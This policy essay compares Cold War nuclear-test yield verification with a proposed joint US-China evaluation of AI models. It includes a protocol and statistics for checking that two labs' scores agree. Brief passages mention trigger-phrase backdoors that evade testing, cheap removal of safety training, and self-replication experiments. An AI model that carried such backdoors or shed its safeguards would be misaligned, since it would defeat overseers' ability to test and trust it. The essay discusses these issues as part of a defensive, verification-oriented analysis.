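*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that a team from three American universities established the first station on July 9, 1986. The Soviet leadership endorsed the scientists' agreement the same day. In its decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the leadership instructed the Foreign Ministry to tell the Americans that the Soviet government would help carry out the agreement.

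The US government had no part in the project and was openly skeptical. That October, American officials refused to let Soviet scientists visit the planned station sites in the United States, on the grounds that the scientists did not represent their government, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The NRDC admitted that it hoped to push the Reagan administration into talks on a complete test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* quotes Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, as saying that the project would show that a ban could be verified.

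At first the stations near Semipalatinsk had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing from August 1985 to February 1987. In September 1987, the American and Soviet teams set off three chemical explosions of known size. Khalturin and colleagues list two 9-ton charges, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one 20-ton charge, with a magnitude of only 2.7. The largest charge probably produced the weakest signal because it blew out through the surface, so less of its energy went into the rock. A yield estimate therefore depends on how the explosive was buried as well as on the region's geology.

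These charges were thousands of times smaller than the disputed nuclear tests, and measuring them could not show whether the Soviet Union had exceeded 150 kilotons. The project mattered more as evidence that Moscow would accept American instruments near its main test site, which American planners in the 1970s had thought unlikely. In April 1988, a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began working with the Academy on a lasting program of seismic stations.

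The White House was less enthusiastic, and in 1987 it rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve government-run stations in the Soviet Union. The next year, the administration told Congress that comparing data from such stations with its preferred method would serve "no practical purpose", but also complained that there was too little data to support seismologists' claims of accuracy.

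### One explosion in each country

The administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion on site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

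American officials said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons. The method required extensive cooperation, because a one-meter error in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons near the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be just as accurate once someone had calibrated the Soviet site, and suggested using CORRTEX to do so.

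In 1987 both governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided to settle the argument over methods by experiment. When the two governments agreed to the plan that December, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that Moscow had dropped its political objections to CORRTEX and that only its accuracy was still in question.

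The United States set off its explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union followed at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Both sides measured the yields on site. The Americans used CORRTEX, and several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to see it work. Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosions so specialists could compare the two kinds of measurement. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five earlier tests.

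An explosion measured both on site and by distant stations provides the missing bias correction. The analyst uses the Nevada formula to calculate the magnitude expected from the on-site yield, then subtracts it from the magnitude the distant stations recorded. If the on-site yield is wrong by a factor of 1.3, the correction is wrong by 0.81 × log 1.3, or about 0.09. In the earlier example, the full and half corrections were 0.2 apart, so even one shared explosion could help considerably in deciding between them. But a single explosion may produce unusually strong or weak waves, so the five earlier yields were valuable too.

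The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the limit, according to a Washington Post report that van der Vink and Paine cite. The Soviet news agency TASS wrote that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, in a story headlined "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. They were probably right, since a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 can measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons. American officials had been much less forgiving when Soviet tests measured slightly over 150 kilotons. These numbers come from newspapers and a state news agency because the American government did not publish the data.

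### The treaty and the remaining disputes

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with leading to ratification on December 11, 1990. A new protocol provided for seismic monitoring of every test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and both countries accepted on-site measurement. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks before ratification, so the United States never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

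Van der Vink and Paine doubt that poor measurement was ever the real obstacle. CORRTEX works only if the testing country announces the explosion and lets the other side drill, so it cannot detect secret tests, as verifying a complete ban would require. They argue that American officials promoted it partly to delay such a ban. Their best evidence is a 1988 article by Frank Gaffney, who opposed a ban and had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote that some in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they could help delay a ban. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had not wanted to offend Washington while seeking cuts in strategic weapons and conventional forces.

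Washington never clearly withdrew its accusation. In February 1990, the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" but said past evidence "suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. It also refused to release the yields of the Soviet test in the joint experiment and the five earlier ones, although a Soviet deputy foreign minister reportedly said Moscow did not object. Lawyers and the NRDC sued for the data, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

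Scientists outside the Soviet Union got their first good check on their yield estimates in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Ringdal (1989) compared four of these yields with Norwegian recordings of Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. The Lg magnitudes matched the published yields much more closely than P-wave magnitudes did. Four explosions are a small sample, but later work agrees. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) credits cooperation between Russian and American seismologists with making yields known at the major test sites. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) finds that a new formula for Semipalatinsk fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well.

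The joint experiment succeeded partly because both countries measured yield in the same unit. A kiloton is 10^12 calories of explosive energy, although the two sides may have differed slightly over which energy to count. Each country also gained access to the other's test site, so scientists could compare on-site and distant readings of the same explosions. But the governments' desire for a treaty probably mattered most. American scientists had understood the bias for two decades, and the Air Force's own panel had accepted the need for a correction in 1977, yet the accusations continued. The measurements still helped governments that wanted to ratify the treaty, because the Senate had twice failed to approve it while senators doubted the yield estimates.

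Model weights are much easier to share than a nuclear test site, and laboratories can repeat a test many times, while each explosion happens only once. But capability has no agreed unit like the kiloton, which is why CAISI and DeepSeek could choose different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about V4 Pro. Two laboratories testing the same model can calibrate their methods against each other, but only on tasks that both run. Access is also unequal because the strongest American models are closed, whereas in 1988 Soviet scientists could work in Nevada in exchange for American access to Semipalatinsk.

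## Whether Washington and Beijing could run a joint test

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. By November, the American side expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. The two countries have not announced any commitment to test a model together, and politicians in both capitals are questioning whether Chinese developers should keep releasing their best models with open weights. A small joint test would still be technically easy, and its details can be worked out in advance.

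### The official talks so far

American and Chinese officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blames the meeting's poor results on a mismatch between the two delegations. Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

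Trump's visit to China from May 13 to 15 ended the freeze, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue four days later, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no details of scope, as AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* points out. (Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, publishes this newsletter.)

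The first US-China meeting on AI took about four months to arrange. It was held in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither side explained what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

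Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave November 27 as the date of the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that round went ahead or what it produced.

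Model testing appears mainly in the American account of the agenda. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators and lists three likely topics: how to classify and grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. It does not list testing, although the governments would eventually have to measure models to grade their risks.

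In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned November round, Gilad Abiri argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring testing into the dialogue. Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than running a joint test, because each side can describe its methods without learning whether the other would get the same score.

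The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so the officials who negotiate tariffs also oversee it. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September session, according to UDN. They have the authority to make a deal, but a dispute over chips could easily delay a technical project. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Scientists would have a better chance of finishing a test if the two governments gave them a separate mandate and a fixed budget at the start.

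### The House committees' report

On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove. They argue that models could be harder to remove because companies can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

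The committees found that American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and performance. They attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities that its developers extracted from American models, and described open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. Their recommendations come under five headings, which include building an American alternative, finding out which models companies are running, and working with allies, but none of the headings concerns Beijing.

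Some of the committees' evidence comes from tests. The foreword cites a finding by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, that a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. The foreword adds that someone could remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A Chinese official reading this would have a good reason to refuse a joint test, since any result showing that a Chinese model is capable could become evidence for restricting it.

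The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is true of any model, because a developer could in principle train one to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, and no test can include every possible phrase. A joint test can show that a model solves certain hacking problems, but it cannot rule out hidden behavior, so even a perfect score would not satisfy a legislator whose main worry is a backdoor.

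Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American organizations need a license to send it controlled goods, software or technology. These rules generally don't cover published weights and public test questions, but they may cover unpublished questions and tools. American scientists can therefore test Z.ai's model on their own, without a license, more easily than they can work with the company.

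### China's new controls and the argument over open release

China has economic and political reasons to let its companies publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* mentions goodwill abroad, business for Chinese cloud services, and the attention that helps startups attract money and staff. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve all their users themselves, and open models put pressure on the high prices of American competitors. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of derivative models on the sharing site Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that Xi endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July.

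By then, Chinese officials had spent weeks discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes the options as ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. The commerce ministry led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

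New AI export controls followed in October. AI Safety in China (2026) called them "not the end of open weight" in its October 29 brief. Restrictions may still grow stricter for the most capable models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may regulate open models in tiers, to balance their risks against their usefulness in winning influence in developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open release, and that China would then be more likely to close itself off than to share what had happened.

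If Beijing kept every future Z.ai model at home, laboratories around the world would still have GLM-5.2 and other models that are already public. But a joint test of GLM-5.2 would become less informative each month about what Chinese developers can currently do, and scientists would lose the easiest way to update the test.

### For and against cooperating

The basic argument for cooperation is that both countries face the same dangers. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. A shared test could help, because officials who receive a warning about a dangerous model need some agreement about what "dangerous" means and how to check for it.

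Chinese scholars have suggested something close to a joint test. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes narrow projects, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would have cooperation include evaluation methods and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Her main condition is reciprocity. She writes that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone, and she objects to treating open-source models in general as a security problem. To meet her condition, Chinese and American scientists who tested a Chinese model would also have to test an American one.

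McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations) that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls, which he thinks is the only way to change Beijing's calculations. The Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to talk about those same controls, which gives his argument some support. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wants the talks to succeed, but he also says in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed over unrelated issues.

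McGuire's objection is much stronger against a treaty than against a test. If China promised not to train a certain kind of model, the United States would have to trust it or find a way to inspect its data centers. If a Chinese laboratory reported a false score for a public model on public tasks, an American laboratory could find out by running the model again. Either side could still act in bad faith before the test, for example by arguing for a year over which tasks to use. That is a reason to set a deadline and publish whatever the scientists have agreed on by then.

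Cooperation could also help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that the risk depends heavily on the area of research. They think that shared protocols and verification mechanisms, which let one party check another's claims about an AI system, look suitable for cooperation.

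A joint hacking test could do harm in several ways. Anyone who read the logs of a successful attack could learn how to carry it out. A better scaffold or prompt raises a model's score but would also help a real attacker, and a laboratory that shared its best one would reveal how it gets the most from its own country's models. A developer could use a list of the tasks its model failed to decide what to train next. Software that a rival supplied for the test could contain malicious code.

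Most of these risks come from the choice of tasks and tools, so the scientists can avoid the worst of them. They can use flaws that software makers have already fixed, a simple public scaffold, and computers disconnected from anything important, and they can leave out biology entirely. But a test this cautious would measure a model's ordinary ability rather than the best an expert team could get from it, and governments would need to remember this when they read the score.

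### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, but in November 2026 it and Concordia AI published one for open models in general. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts the three-zone system that Concordia AI developed with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the most advanced in the world. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai, which has an obvious interest in a framework that allows it to keep releasing weights.

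The main problem with the original system is that it relies on controls that disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. For a model in the yellow zone, a company would normally check who its users are, filter requests and monitor use. It can't do any of this once strangers have the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore redefine the zones as follows.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
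|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable for the model and for altered versions of it | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, or gives access only to selected users or through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for some danger, such as hacking or biology | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

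The condition for green is strict because it covers versions whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of further training undid it. If that holds for most models, a developer should choose the zone almost entirely by what the model could do if it never refused. By this reasoning, GLM-5.2's refusals in CAISI's tests matter much less than its score on ExploitBench.

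The framework uses four considerations to decide where a threshold lies. Three add to the danger: the environment in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, and the model's capability after a well-resourced team has retrained it. The fourth is society's resilience, which includes how quickly companies fix security flaws. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb.

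Resilience differs between countries, so the same weights can be acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. American and Chinese scientists could agree on what GLM-5.2 can do while their governments disagree on whether it is acceptable, without either government contradicting the scientists. A joint test could therefore cover capability alone and leave each country to assess its own resilience.

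The framework asks for two kinds of evidence about capability, one of which is worst-case analysis. This means altering the model as an attacker would and then testing it. Tse and colleagues say this gives a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract than ordinary testing does. A richer or more patient team might still extract more than the testers did, so the result is not strictly an upper bound.

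Marginal analysis compares a new model with what people can already use. If the model exceeds the best closed models, Tse and colleagues want the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. They want standardized tests for a model that matches the best closed models, and only light measures for one well below them. A Chinese developer using this approach therefore has to know how its model compares with GPT and Claude. CAISI can measure this better than any Chinese laboratory, because American companies switch off their filters for it. Z.ai could use CAISI's measurements even if it disliked the conclusions.

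How much new ability GLM-5.2 adds depends on whether the American model used as the baseline has its filters on. With its filters off, Opus 4.8 scored well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, so by that comparison GLM-5.2 adds nothing new. But the public can use only the filtered version, which blocks much of the work ExploitBench tests, so for an ordinary criminal nearly all of GLM-5.2's ability may be new. Under the framework, developers are supposed to compare a release with proprietary models, but it doesn't specify which version to use, and that choice could move a model from the lightest category to the strictest.

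Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, since Fudan University's self-replication experiments depended on open weights.

GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful release, because Z.ai gave it to vetted security partners before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues do not say which zone they would put it in. A staged release that ends in full publication makes sense for a yellow model only if something has changed by the last stage, for example, if software makers have fixed the flaws the model can find.

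The framework is more useful for deciding what a joint test should measure than for scoring the results. It explains which dangers to measure and why altered versions matter, but it recommends a "holistic judgment" and gives no numerical threshold for rating hacking ability yellow, so two laboratories could both follow it and disagree. It does, however, draw heavily on work that American and British officials already know, including two posts by UK AISI and a NIST report on monitoring. Concordia AI also held one of the preparatory workshops in Shanghai with FAR.AI, an American nonprofit. A joint project could borrow the framework's ideas without asking Washington to endorse a document co-written by a company on the Entity List.

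### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is an illustration that neither government has proposed. It would test whether an American and a Chinese laboratory can get the same result from the same model, which they have never publicly attempted. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be natural candidates, since both have used the testing software Inspect.

The laboratories start by choosing one released model from each country, for example Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both are already public, so neither side reveals a new capability, and the exchange is reciprocal in the way Cai demands. The test isn't meant to rank the two models, which differ in age. But CAISI's 2025 headline would have been harder to support if it had given equal prominence to the comparison between open models, in which DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks.

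The two laboratories then standardize everything that could make the same model behave differently. Each laboratory hashes every file and compares the hashes with its partner's. They also have to agree on numerical precision. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits per weight, and if each laboratory rounded the sixteen-bit weights in its own way, their files would differ. One of them should therefore do the conversion and share the result with its hash. The agreed settings include the chat format, randomness, token budget, scaffold and any special prompts. If only one laboratory used Z.ai's recommended mathematics prompt, for example, their scores would probably differ.

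The laboratories may have to use different chips, because American export controls limit what a Chinese laboratory can buy. They can estimate how much this affects the answers by running a short trial on perhaps 30 tasks before the real test. The developers should also see the configuration then, so that OpenAI or Z.ai can object to a setting before they know how their models scored.

The test uses both public and private tasks, and each laboratory runs all the public ones. For the private set, each laboratory sends 50 tasks it has written to a third party, along with a hash that would reveal any later changes. The third party downloads both models and runs all 100 tasks on them. Because the weights are public, the private tasks never have to reach the rival laboratory or either developer. Singapore's AI Safety Institute could be the third party, since it led the allied network's multilingual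 test. If Beijing objects that the United States also belongs to that network, each side could nominate an observer to watch the runs.

If CAISI had given PortBench, its private programming test, to such a third party, someone independent could have checked whether the test's instructions and grading were fair.

Before the first run, the laboratories write an analysis plan and publish a hash of it. The plan specifies the main score, how to count an attempt that runs out of tokens, and how to weight the subjects in any combined score. CAISI's choice of weights affected how far V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6. If the two laboratories couldn't agree on weights, they could commit to reporting the results under both sets. The plan must also define what it means for their scores to agree.

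### How closely the scores should agree

Suppose the public tasks are the 285 hacking problems in CTF-Archive-Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% in CAISI's test. If p is the success rate and n the number of tasks, the standard error of one laboratory's score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.393 × 0.607/285) = 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, or 4.1 points. Chance would keep the difference within 1.96 × 4.1, or about 8 points, 95% of the time.

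An allowance of 8 points would hide real faults in the joint test, because the formula includes the chance that one laboratory draws easier tasks than the other. That allowance is right if each laboratory draws its own 285 tasks from a large collection, but in the joint test both run the same 285 tasks.

To see how much smaller it should be, let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i. The quantity p(1 − p) in the formula is the sum of two parts:

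p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Some of the variation in a model's score comes from differences in task difficulty, and the rest comes from the model's inconsistency across attempts at the same task. When both laboratories use the same tasks, the first part cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving only the second.

Suppose GLM-5.2 always solves 84 of the 285 tasks, never solves 145, and solves the other 56 half the time. Its expected score is (84 + 28)/285, or 39.3%, the same as in CAISI's test. The laboratories' results can differ only on the 56 uncertain tasks. Each of these adds 0.5 to the variance of the difference in tasks solved, for a total of 28. The standard error is √28, or 5.3 tasks, so a difference due to chance would be within about 10 tasks, or 3.6 points, 95% of the time.

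| Design | 95% allowance, one attempt per task | 95% allowance, five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory draws its own 285 tasks | 8.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Both laboratories run the same 285 tasks | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |

Extra attempts help much more when the tasks are the same, because repetition averages out the model's inconsistency but not differences in difficulty between sets of tasks.

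The 84, 145 and 56 are made up, but the laboratories don't need to know the real numbers. They can count the tasks on which their results differ. Say they disagree on 28 tasks, of which Washington's run solved 20 and Shanghai's solved 8. If chance were the only cause, the 28 should split roughly evenly, with a standard error of √28, or about 5.3 tasks, in the difference. The difference here is 12 tasks, or 4.2 points, which the 8-point rule would have counted as agreement. But a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 4% of the time, so the scientists should look for another cause.

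Two models and two public benchmarks give four comparisons, with a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one false alarm. The plan can correct for this by requiring a difference of 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises the allowance in the example from 10 tasks to 13. A false alarm does little harm, since the scientists only have to recheck the logs.

The narrower allowance applies only to whether the laboratories measured the same thing. As an estimate of GLM-5.2's general hacking ability, the 39.3% still has the full standard error of 2.9 points, because another set of 285 problems might have been easier or harder.

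DeepSeek scored V4 Pro at 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, and CAISI scored it at 74%. By the same arithmetic, if both ran all 500 tasks once, even the looser rule would allow a gap of only about 5 points, and the actual gap was 6.6. With an agreement rule, both sides would have known at once that something other than luck separated their scores, but they would have needed the logs to find out what it was.

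### Exchanging logs and publishing together

After the runs, the laboratories exchange full logs for the public tasks before either announces a score. They start with the tasks on which their results differ. A few dozen transcripts are enough to show whether one laboratory cut answers off too early or misread the model's final answer, as Singapore did in the network's first exercise. The scaffold is public and simple, so the logs reveal little about either side's best methods. For the private tasks, the third party releases only the result of each task, identified by number.

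The scientists fix any mistake they find and report both the old and new scores. They also report any difference they can't explain. A second laboratory with the logs would probably have noticed before publication that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's text and table disagreed about whether any model got past a firewall.

The final document would have three parts. The first would give the scores and whatever both laboratories agree they mean, such as "both sites measured the same success rate within the agreed allowance". The second would contain each laboratory's dissents, in its own words. The third would list questions the test did not address, which should include the closed models and anything about political content. Both laboratories would publish the document at the same hour, in English and Chinese, after checking each other's translations.

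The dissents are important because the two sides will often agree on a score but disagree about what it means. CAISI might write that GLM-5.2's score shows a danger to companies with weak defenses, and the Shanghai laboratory might answer that those companies can use the same model to find their flaws before attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for defensive work in July, which gives the second view some basis. Readers would see both opinions next to the agreed score.

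No protocol could stop Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from announcing that American AI dominates, or a Chinese ministry from announcing that China has caught up. But the agreed text, signed by an American and a Chinese laboratory, would already be public, so a reporter could ask either side which sentence supported its claim. In 1988, TASS and the State Department argued over the meaning of a Nevada explosion while the American government kept the data private. After a joint test of two public models, other scientists could use the weights, tasks and logs.
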